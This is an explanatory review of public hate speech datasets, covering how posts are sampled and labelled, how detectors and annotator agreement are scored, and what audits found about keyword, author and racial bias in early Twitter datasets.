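# Public hate speech datasets: what they cover, how their labels vary by annotator, and whether models trained on them transfer

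## How a hate speech dataset is made and judged

A hate speech dataset is a collection of social media posts that people have read and labelled as hateful or not. Researchers use these datasets to train and test detectors, which are programs that give a new post a label or a score. Platforms want detectors because moderators cannot read hundreds of millions of posts a day. Social scientists want them to measure how much hate circulates. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) adds a third use, finding people under attack who may need support. Large language models can now classify posts from an instruction, without labelled examples (zero-shot classification), but human labels are still needed to check their answers.

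Most public hate speech datasets date from 2016 or later. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 of them in 36 languages, using a broad definition of hate speech that includes abusive and offensive language. About half contain posts from Twitter, now X.

### Hateful, offensive and toxic

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Twitter, takes its definition from the platform's policy. Under that policy, a hateful post directly attacks a protected group or incites violence against it, where a protected group is one defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. A mild, made-up example about a fictional country is "People from Norland are all cheats and should not be allowed to live here."

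An offensive post is rude, profane or insulting but does not attack a protected group, such as "That referee is a complete idiot." "Toxic" is the loosest of the three words. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) uses it as an umbrella term for hate speech, offensive language, harassment and bullying. The other two examples are therefore toxic, and so is "Nobody here likes you, so log off and stay off", though it contains no swearword and mentions no group.

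"Offensive" has two meanings in this literature. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) treat offensive language as a broad class that includes hate speech. In datasets with the classes hateful, offensive and neutral, the offensive class excludes hateful posts. A detector trained on one meaning will therefore appear to make errors on a dataset that uses the other.

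### From posts to labels

The first step in making a dataset is choosing which posts to label. A random sample is representative but expensive to label, because hate is rare. Tonneau and colleagues estimated the prevalence of hate, its share of all posts, at 0.29% on the day of Twitter they studied. At that rate, a team that wanted 3,000 hateful posts would have to read about a million. Most teams instead sample where they expect to find hate. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 of the 135 datasets used keyword sampling, which means searching for listed words or hashtags. The survey also counted 26 datasets that collected what people wrote to particular accounts or on particular pages, and 25 that collected what particular users wrote. Many teams combined methods.

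The resulting datasets contain a much higher proportion of hate than any platform does. Across the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content was abusive in some way, compared with a share in ordinary use that they put at probably under 1%. Two datasets built without searching for abuse contained about 1%. Keyword sampling also misses posts that misspell a slur or attack people without using a listed word, so annotators never see them. When posts are collected over only a few weeks, the dataset reflects the events of those weeks. Because teams had sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, Vidgen and Derczynski suspected that detectors were learning right-wing ways of talking along with the hate.

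The team then writes guidelines, which contain the definition of hate speech and instructions for annotators. Guidelines can be prescriptive, setting one standard for everyone, or descriptive, asking for each annotator's own judgement. Of the 135 datasets, 41 had their own definition, 71 borrowed an earlier one and 23 had none. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed guidelines for only 16 of the 63 datasets they reviewed, so outsiders often cannot check how a definition was applied.

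Small differences in how hate speech is defined change the labels of whole categories of posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet because it attacks people for their politics. The 2026 audit, by much the same team and with tweets from the same day, follows a policy definition that does not list political groups, so the same sentence would be offensive at most. The guidelines also set which labels annotators can choose. In some datasets they only mark a post as hateful or not, while in others they do that first and then label the kind of hate or the target group, the group under attack. A reply can be impossible to judge without the conversation around it, but annotators seem to have been shown the whole conversation in only three of the 63 older datasets.

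Experts or trained workers labelled 28 of those 63 datasets, and crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, labelled 21. An "expert" may be a scholar of prejudice or an undergraduate with a little training. Vidgen and Derczynski also warn that specialists in language technology may pass over humour or subtle hate because they expect a detector to fail on it. Crowd workers cost less, but hiring them makes most sense when many of them read each post, and some projects use only three. For 78 of the 135 datasets in the later survey, there is no information about the annotators, such as their age, gender or language, so nobody can tell whose idea of an attack the labels reflect.

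Some teams check their annotators' work. For *HateDay*, annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached a set level. In the 2026 audit, the first author hid four posts with known answers in every batch of 2,500 and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed one. About half of the datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues have no clear report of any such check.

Usually several annotators read each post, and the team combines their answers into one aggregated label. Forty-eight datasets used a simple majority vote, 27 used additional annotators and eight settled disputes in meetings. With three annotators, a majority vote gives a post the same label whether two or three of them called it hateful, and whether one or none did. Nine datasets dropped the posts on which annotators disagreed. This removes the hardest cases, so tests on the remaining posts are likely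 to overstate how well a detector works. Combining labels can also introduce one person's interpretation. In the 2026 audit, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, which makes the labels more consistent but also more dependent on his judgment. When teams publish disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's answer separate, others can combine the answers differently.

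Finally, the team splits the posts into a training set, from which the detector learns, and a test set, which it does not see until the end. Yin and Zubiaga point out that this assumes training posts, test posts and all future posts come from the same distribution. A random split ensures this only for the training and test posts. Both sets contain posts found with the same search terms, from the same weeks, and labelled by the same annotators, so a detector can score well by learning patterns in how the posts were collected and labelled that have little to do with hate.

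A dataset can change even after it is published. To comply with platform rules, some teams publish only tweet IDs, so other researchers must download the text themselves and can't retrieve tweets that have since disappeared. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within a year. Abusive posts disappear faster than harmless ones, and the most open abuse probably disappears first, so two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may get different mixes of posts.

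### Scoring a detector

A detector's decisions on a test set fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are hateful posts that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are hateful posts that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless posts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless posts that it leaves alone. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a paper for biologists that applies to any search for something rare, give the standard formulas:

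- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are hateful
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the detector flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that it flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use when hateful posts are rare. Where 0.29% of posts are hateful, a program that never flags anything is right 99.71% of the time. F1 can mislead when most posts are hateful. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that in a dataset with 70% hate, a program that flags every post has 70% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Many papers therefore report macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each class. The program that flags everything gets 0.82 for the hateful class and 0 for the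 harmless one, so its macro-averaged F1 is 0.41.

Precision depends on both the detector and the share of posts that are hateful. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. The table shows its results on 100,000 posts, first with the share of hate that a typical dataset might have and then with the share on Twitter.

| | 30% of posts hateful | 0.29% of posts hateful |
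|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 30,000 | 290 |
| Hateful posts flagged (80%) | 24,000 | 232 |
| Harmless posts | 70,000 | 99,710 |
| Harmless posts flagged (5%) | 3,500 | 4,986 |
| Precision | 24,000 / 27,500 = 87% | 232 / 5,218 = 4% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

About 87% of the detector's flags are correct in the first column, but fewer than 5% of the same detector's flags are correct in the second, because harmless posts make up a much larger share of the total there. To reach 87% precision on Twitter, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless post in 3,000, instead of one in 20.

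In practice, the two error rates change with the posts being classified. Recall may fall on kinds of hate that the training set lacked. The false positive rate might rise or fall, because harmless posts found by searching for slurs are harder to tell from hate than the everyday remarks that are common in a random sample from a platform.

Most detectors give each post a score and leave the user to choose a cutoff above which posts are flagged. A lower cutoff raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision covers all cutoffs at once. To calculate it, we rank the posts from highest score to lowest, find the precision at each hateful post among the posts up to that point, and take the mean of those values. If a list has two hateful posts, ranked first and fourth, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Average precision is the area under the curve on a graph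 of precision against recall.

Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a random ranking has an expected area under the precision-recall curve of P / (P + N), where P is the number of hateful posts and N the number of harmless ones. This is the prevalence of hate in the dataset. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore no better than chance on a dataset with 30% hate, but about a hundred times better than chance on a random sample of Twitter posts, where about 0.3% are hateful. Average precision scores from two datasets are hard to compare unless the prevalence of each is also reported.

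### Scoring the annotators

All these measures take the labels as correct. To see how far annotators support one another's labels, researchers use an agreement coefficient, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of posts on which two annotators agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each labeled posts at random but kept their own rate of hateful labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

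If two annotators each mark 40 of 1,000 posts as hateful, and 20 of those posts are the same, they agree on those 20 and on the 940 that both call harmless. That is 960 posts, so Po is 0.96. By chance, both would call a post hateful with probability 0.04 × 0.04 and harmless with probability 0.96 × 0.96, which gives a Pe of 0.9232. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48.

The 96% agreement comes almost entirely from posts that nobody would think hateful. Of the 60 posts that at least one of the two annotators marked as hateful, both marked only 20. If one annotator's labels were treated as correct, the other's would have 50% precision and 50% recall. A detector with an F1 of 0.5 against such labels might therefore do as well as a second human reader.

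Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is too low when one class is rare. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables that both have 85% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.70 where the two classes are about equally common and 0.32 where one class is rare. They regard this as a defect and recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, which is 0.82 for the second table. For the two annotators above, the B-statistic would be about 0.96, which would hide their trouble agreeing on hateful posts. Kappa's sensitivity to rare classes therefore seems useful for hate speech, although it makes kappas hard to compare between datasets with different shares of hate.

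In the Twitter audit, for example, annotators also marked scams and adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but kappa averaged only 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content across the eight languages. For the main labels (hateful, offensive or neutral), Tonneau and colleagues report a kappa of 0.50, which is conventionally considered "moderate". They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, compares observed with expected disagreement and can be used even when some annotators skipped some posts.

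### Coverage, labels and transfer

Research on these datasets since 2016 has focused on three questions: which kinds of hate the datasets fail to cover, how much the labels depend on who read the post and what instructions they had, and whether a detector trained on one dataset transfers to other platforms and later posts.

A high test score alone doesn't show that a dataset covers hate speech well, that its labels are reliable, or that a detector trained on it will work elsewhere. Hate speech that the keywords missed is absent from both the training and test sets, so failing to recognise it doesn't lower a detector's score. The score measures agreement with the aggregated label, and a post that split the annotators two to one counts as much as one on which they all agreed, even though three other people might have voted the other way. The test posts also come from the same collection as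 the training posts, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector works on posts from other sources.

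## The first open datasets and what audits found in them, 2016–2019

The researchers who built the first open datasets could collect posts almost for free, but they needed people to label them. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, gathered 32 million tweets in 11 days from a public feed of 1% of Twitter's traffic. They put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. They initially paid crowd workers five cents for every ten tweets, and five workers labeled each tweet. At that rate, finding 1,000 examples of a kind of abuse that makes up 0.1% of tweets would cost about $25,000 in a random sample, but $500 in a sample where it makes up 5%.

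Most teams therefore used keyword sampling, and their choice of words largely determined which topics, target groups and authors entered the dataset.

### Five datasets that later work reused

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for 17 terms over two months. Some were slurs and others were topics, such as "immigrant" and "islam terrorism". They included "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, because viewers often posted sexist tweets about its female contestants. The search returned 136,052 tweets, and they labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. Their guidelines list 11 criteria, including using a sexist or racial slur and criticising a minority without a well-founded argument.

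An outside annotator, a 25-year-old gender studies student, then reviewed the labels. Kappa was 0.84, which is high for this task, but seeing the authors' labels first probably made her more likely to agree. About 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, the authors had labelled a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on the cooking show as sexist, and she had not.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from ordinary swearing. They started from Hatebase, an online lexicon of terms that internet users had reported as hateful, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had used one of its terms. They downloaded these users' timelines, a total of 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the lexicon. At least three crowd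 workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The researchers told the workers that a slur alone did not make a tweet hateful.

A majority of annotators called only about 5% of the tweets hate speech, and they were unanimous on just 1.3%. Most of the rest were offensive, but some were harmless tweets containing lexicon words such as "bird" and "charlie". The team's best detector had an F1 of 0.90 overall but only 0.51 for the hate class (precision 0.44, recall 0.61). The overall figure is high mainly because three quarters of the tweets were offensive and the detector recognised those well. The hateful tweets it mistook for harmless ones tended to contain no slur or swearword. Annotators tended to label sexist language offensive rather than hateful, whereas sexism is the larger of the two hateful classes in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

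Founta and colleagues tried to stay closer to a random sample, using a method they call boosted random sampling. After removing spam, retweets and tweets in other languages, they chose about 70,000 of their 80,000 tweets at random. They chose the other 10,000 because a program rated them strongly negative in tone and they contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. In an equal mix of 10,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets, almost half of the annotations were abusive or hateful, while about 4% of tweets in the random part were. The boosted part is a form of keyword sampling, so hateful tweets without a listed word could enter the dataset only through the random part.

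The team also tested which labels annotators could tell apart. In trials on a few hundred tweets, crowd workers confused "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", and hardly ever chose "cyberbullying". The team therefore merged the first three labels as "abusive", dropped "cyberbullying", and kept "hateful", "spam" and "normal". In the full dataset, at least four of the five annotators agreed on 55.9% of the tweets. Almost half of the annotators came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States, though all the tweets were in English.

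de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, chose a place instead of a word list. They took posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, spread evenly over 22 sub-forums and their users, and split them into sentences. To count as hate, a sentence had to be a deliberate attack, aimed at a specific group and motivated by aspects of that group's identity. A request for recordings of Nazi speeches did not count, because it attacked nobody. Only 11.3% of the sentences met all three conditions. Annotators could open earlier posts in the conversation, and did so for 22.7% of the hateful sentences but only 8% of the others. In the two test batches, Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 and 0.63.

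*SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes HatEval, a shared task in which 74 teams competed to build detectors for the same data. The task was to decide whether tweets in English and Spanish were hateful towards women or immigrants. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* reports that one team's F1 was about 0.81 on the training data but 0.36 on the official test set, so even two parts of one dataset can differ a good deal.

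| Dataset | Source and sampling | Size | Share hateful | Classes and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Twitter, 17 search terms | 16,914 tweets | 32% (20% sexist, 12% racist) | Racist, sexist or neither; the authors, with one outside reviewer |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Twitter, terms from the Hatebase lexicon | 24,802 tweets | About 5% | Hate speech, offensive or neither; three or more crowd workers per tweet |
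| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Twitter, 87.5% random and 12.5% boosted | 80,000 tweets | 7.5% of all judgements | Hateful, abusive, spam or normal; five crowd workers per tweet |
| de Gibert and colleagues, 2018 | Stormfront, spread over sub-forums and users | 9,916 sentences after cleaning | 11.3% | Hate, no hate, hate only in combination, or skip; a small team, including three of the authors, that wrote the guidelines together |
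| HatEval, 2019 | Twitter, hate against women and immigrants | 9,000 tweets in the version used in the audit of validation errors below | 42% | Hateful or not, with further labels for aggression and for individual or group targets |

The shares in the table are based on different definitions of hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga point out that HatEval and the Waseem and Hovy dataset count only certain types of hate as positive, while Davidson and Founta include any type. An attack on a religious group would therefore be labeled hateful in some of these datasets but not in HatEval, unless the target was also a woman or an immigrant. A slur alone could qualify a post as hateful for Waseem and Hovy, but not for Davidson or de Gibert.

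The datasets also changed after publication. Waseem and Hovy released only tweet IDs, and later papers worked with 16,165, then 14,949, then 10,458 of the original 16,914 tweets. In June 2020, Madukwe, Gao and Xue could retrieve only 18,943 of the 80,000 tweets in the Founta dataset (*In Data We Trust*, 2020). *HateCheck* (2020), a paper on functional tests for hate speech detectors, describes a later version of the Founta dataset with the full text of 99,996 tweets, of which 5.0% are labeled hateful and 27.2% abusive.

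### Topic and keyword bias

By 2018 the Waseem and Hovy dataset was a common benchmark, and researchers began to examine its contents more closely. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) tried to replicate the original results and analysed the tweets for bias. The two audits of 2019 then measured how much the sampling had raised detectors' scores.

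Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets. They merged each dataset's classes into abusive and not abusive, trained the same simple text classifier on each dataset, and counted how many of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. Posts with such words should be easier to detect, and scores were mostly higher for datasets where more of the abusive posts contained them. In the Founta dataset, 75.9% of abusive posts contained a listed word and macro-averaged F1 was 0.87. In a set of Facebook posts, the figures were 32.7% and 0.70. The exception was the Waseem and Hovy dataset, where only 44.4% of abusive tweets contained a listed word but F1 was 0.80.

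To find out what the classifier was using, the authors ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

PMI(word, abusive) = log [ p(word and abusive) / (p(word) × p(abusive)) ]

Here p(word) is the share of posts that contain the word, p(abusive) is the share that are abusive, and p(word and abusive) is the share that contain the word and are abusive. If a word is equally common in abusive and non-abusive posts, the ratio is 1 and PMI is 0. In the version of the dataset that Wiegand and colleagues used, 35.3% of tweets were abusive, so a word that occurred only in abusive tweets would have a ratio of 1 / 0.353, or about 2.8.

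The top ten words in the Founta dataset were swearwords, slurs and insults. Those in the Waseem and Hovy dataset included "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver". Many of its sexist tweets argue that women should not commentate on football, and the search used to collect the data found very few harmless tweets about the game. A classifier can therefore learn to treat "football" as a sign of abuse. Because the test tweets come from the same search, this raises its test score and makes it appear to recognise sexism that contains no slur. But it may also flag a harmless tweet like "Great football on television tonight".

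Wiegand and colleagues tested this on 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when they read the tweets themselves, they found that at most 5% were. With 350 tweets flagged and no more than 25 abusive, the classifier's precision on this sample was at most about 7%.

They then removed words from the dataset and retrained the classifier. Removing 25 topic words that they judged unrelated to abuse lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. The search terms had helped the classifier because each brought in a different mix of tweets. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. Keyword sampling excludes hate that lacks the search terms, and it can also bias a classifier by turning those terms into clues to the label.

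The other datasets built around topics had similar problems. In one with many antisemitic posts, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the posts in that dataset that mentioned the word "Jew" were abusive. In the Facebook set, common Arabic first names were associated with abuse. A detector trained on such data might flag people for naming their religion or signing their name. Labelling can also add bias against African American dialect, which *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) examined in several of these datasets.

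### Author bias and errors in validation

Waseem and Hovy reported that nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets in their dataset, but later papers mostly overlooked this. Wiegand and colleagues found that a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and that two users wrote over 70% of the sexist ones. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, counted all the hateful tweets together and found that two users wrote 65% of them. Davidson's dataset is less concentrated among a few users. According to *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), 566 users wrote its hateful tweets, which number fewer than 1,500.

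Arango and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that labels every tweet by one user as sexist, every tweet by a second user as racist, and all other tweets as harmless. The first user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the second wrote 96% of the racist ones. Suppose that neither user posted anything harmless, and that a sample of 1,000 tweets has the dataset's proportions of 200 sexist, 120 racist and 680 neither. The program would find 88 of the sexist tweets and 115 of the racist ones, with no false positives for either label. Its F1 would be 0.61 for sexism, 0.98 for racism and 0.92 for neither. The average would be 0.87 weighted by class size, which is the figure Arango and colleagues give, and 0.84 unweighted. A real detector does not see the author's name, but it can learn a prolific author's favourite phrases and subjects. When that author's tweets are in both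 the training and test sets, this raises the detector's score in much the same way.

The paper re-examines two detectors that had reported F1 scores above 0.9 on this dataset, one by Badjatiya and colleagues from 2017 and one by Agrawal and Awekar from 2018. It reproduces both scores with the published code, then identifies an error in each detector.

Badjatiya's detector first learns to represent words as lists of numbers, then trains a classifier on those numbers. The code learned the numbers from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets and their labels, so information about the right answers leaked into the classifier's training.

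Agrawal and Awekar had copied the hateful tweets to make up for their small number, a common technique, but they did it before splitting the data, so copies of one tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues work through a case with three copies of each hateful tweet and 15% of the data in the test set. The chance that a tweet has copies in both sets is 1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³, or about 38%. A hateful tweet in the test set has at least one copy in the training set with probability 1 − 0.15², or about 98%, so a program that only memorised the training tweets would recognise almost all the hateful tweets in the test set.

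Correcting these errors lowered the scores by 15 to 20 points. The authors then split the data by user, so that nobody's tweets were in both sets. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 at each stage. The first two rows use three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the last row uses two (hateful or not).

| | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.93 | 0.95 |
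| Validation error corrected | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| No user in both training and test sets | 0.44 | 0.35 |

About half of the tweets in the last test were hateful, judging from the reported precision and recall, so random guessing would have scored about 0.5. The detectors labelled nearly every tweet harmless. One found 15% of the hateful tweets and the other found 4%.

Splitting the data by user is a severe test, however. The split kept at least 85% of each class in the training set, so the most prolific racist and sexist users always had to be there. The detectors learned mainly from a few users who kept returning to the same subjects, and were tested on occasional offenders, who may have written about other things. Some of the drop probably comes from this change of subject, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of testing on unfamiliar users.

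Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added the hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset, for a total of 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before. Training on this set raised F1 for the hateful class on HatEval from 0.21 to 0.53 for one detector and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other. They attribute the gain to the better spread of users, but the changes also brought in new kinds of hate and raised the share of hateful tweets from 32% to 42%, either of which could have helped. The scores are modest, since flagging every tweet in HatEval would give an F1 of 0.59.

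### What the audits did not show

Neither audit shows that a skewed sample is useless for training. After Wiegand and colleagues removed the 25 topic words, the classifier still had an F1 of 0.75, although they warn that other biased words remained. Their proposed remedies also keep the original tweets. They suggest adding random tweets that mention football, so that the word no longer predicts abuse, and limiting the number of posts per author. A detector can learn from hateful posts found by keyword if the harmless posts are varied enough to keep it from relying on shortcuts such as topic words.

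The concentration of hate speech among a few authors also partly reflects what happens online. Arango and colleagues themselves say that a very small part of the online community produces most hate speech. A platform looking for repeat offenders could reasonably use what it knows about a user, and *You Are What You Tweet* tries to improve detection by profiling users from their past tweets. Wiegand and colleagues argue that abuse on a real platform comes from far more than a handful of people, so author information will help less there than on this dataset. These views are compatible, because a score that depends on knowing the author is weak evidence of how a detector will handle posts by new users but may be a fair estimate of how it will handle later posts by the same users.

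The comparison of sampling methods is weaker evidence than the football test. Wiegand's six datasets differ in platform, topic and guidelines as well as sampling, so any of these could explain the differences in score. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to hold the other factors constant by applying both methods to the same source. They drew samples from two large collections, Wikipedia discussions and comments on the platform Civil Comments, choosing some at random and others by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with random samples and 0.52 with topic samples on Wikipedia, and 0.34 and 0.29 on Civil Comments. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect in both collections, but scores differed more between the collections than between the methods. The collections also have different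 labels, so the platform alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

Most of the detailed findings concern a single dataset, Waseem and Hovy's, which Wiegand and colleagues chose for their experiments because it showed the strongest effects. The experiments were possible only because Waseem and Hovy had carefully documented their search terms. Wiegand and colleagues also suggested testing detectors on a different dataset from the one used in training, which soon became its own line of research.

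### A later check of ten datasets

Jaf and Barakat (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of public hatespeech datasets*, extended this kind of comparison to ten datasets, including those of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, and de Gibert. They chose the datasets from an online catalogue to vary the platform, size, content type, post length and publication year. According to the 2024 preprint, they reduced all labels to hate or not hate, discarded posts with ambiguous labels, and removed posts from the larger class until the two classes were the same size. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

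When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, Davidson's ranked first with an F1 of 0.93. A set of 150,000 tweets with images by Gomez and colleagues ranked last with 0.70, although it was one of the largest. When each model was tested on the other nine datasets, the one trained on Davidson's fell to sixth place, with an average F1 of 0.58. A high score within a dataset was therefore a poor guide to its value for training, as the 2019 audits had suggested. The paper comparing the ten datasets concludes that a dataset's quality matters more than its size.

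Their method makes the scores hard to interpret. They balanced the classes, so half of the test posts are hateful, which raises precision far above what a platform would see. The choice of labels matters even more. Only 2,860 of Davidson's 24,802 tweets remained, so they had apparently discarded most or all of the offensive class. The hard part of that dataset was telling hateful tweets from offensive ones. Without it, the task is much easier than the one on which the original detector had an F1 of 0.51 for hate. They were also inconsistent, because they counted offensive memes in another dataset as hate. That dataset had only 606 posts after balancing, so its F1 of 0.90, the second highest, comes from a test on about 120 posts.

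The Gomez dataset may have ranked last partly because its labels were swapped in training. One table in the preprint lists 112,787 of its posts as hateful and 25,263 as not hateful, and the next table reverses the two numbers. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the model trained on it labelled no more than 35% of either class correctly, so reversing every answer would have made it right at least 65% of the time. Swapped labels would produce this pattern, but real differences between the datasets could too.

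The statistical analysis is the weakest part. For each dataset, Jaf and Barakat counted how often 1,523 Hatebase terms occurred in the hateful and harmless posts, and ran a t-test on the difference. They misread a p-value of 0 as meaning that the patterns arose by chance. A p-value close to 0 means that a difference this large would be very unlikely if chance were the only cause. Davidson's dataset had no significant difference, which is unsurprising because the team had used the same lexicon to find all of its tweets, hateful or not.

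The paper also reports that a regression on seven properties of the datasets, such as size, average post length and the p-value, explained 84% of the variation in F1 scores. With only ten datasets, seven random predictors would explain about 78% on average, so this result offers little support for the claim that these properties determine how well a detector learns.

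## How labels change with the annotator, 2016–2026

A single aggregated label per post makes sense only if different annotators would choose much the same label. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, using 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis that they collected by searching for ten hashtags and filtering the results. Six researchers who knew the usual definitions labelled the tweets, with two reading each one, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38. One of their hard cases is "the refugees will live off our money", an unfair generalisation that may or may not be hate speech.

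They then asked 56 internet users to rate 20 tweets. Of these users, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. The definition did not consistently improve agreement, but people who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group.

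As groups, however, the participants agreed well. The tweets that many people in one group called hate speech were mostly the ones that many people in the other group did, with a correlation of 0.895 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological testing, shows how individuals can disagree so much while group averages hardly differ:

reliability of an average = (k × a) / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

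Here k is the number of annotators and a is the reliability of a single annotator, which alpha approximates fairly well. The formula gives the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of k annotators. If a is 0.2, this correlation is 0.43 for panels of three and 0.86 for panels of 25. With three annotators per post, which is common, the label depends a good deal on which three people read it.

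Larger panels only remove differences between annotators that cancel out. If most of the available annotators share a background or outlook that affects their judgement, a panel of 25 will lean the same way as a panel of three. Most later studies therefore compare groups of annotators, and their results bear on three separate claims: that groups differ on average, that they differ on particular posts, and that members of the targeted group are the better judges. Two groups can flag the same number of posts but disagree about which ones, and neither kind of difference shows which group is right.

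### Activists, crowd workers and African American English

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets, of which 2,876 came from the earlier dataset by Waseem and Hovy. Amateurs, recruited without any selection, called more of the tweets racist or sexist than the activists did. This comparison shows only that the amateurs were stricter on average. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference as amateurs mislabelling posts, which assumes that the activists were right.

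*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) examines how detectors treat African American English, a variety of English used by many Black Americans and some other people. The researchers trained a simple text classifier on each of five datasets, including Waseem's activist-labelled tweets and 20,360 tweets that Golbeck and colleagues had labelled as harassment or not. They ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of American users. An earlier project had linked tweets to census data for the places where people posted them, and learned which words were associated with which population. Users whose tweets strongly matched the language of Black neighbourhoods supplied 1.1 million "Black-aligned" tweets, and users whose language matched white neighbourhoods supplied 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones.

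| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, activist labels | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
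| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones, so expert annotators did not remove the gap. Nobody labelled the comparison tweets, so the true rates of sexism are unknown. Some of the gap comes from vocabulary. The n-word in its "-a" spelling appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets that contained the same slur, the gap was usually smaller but did not disappear.

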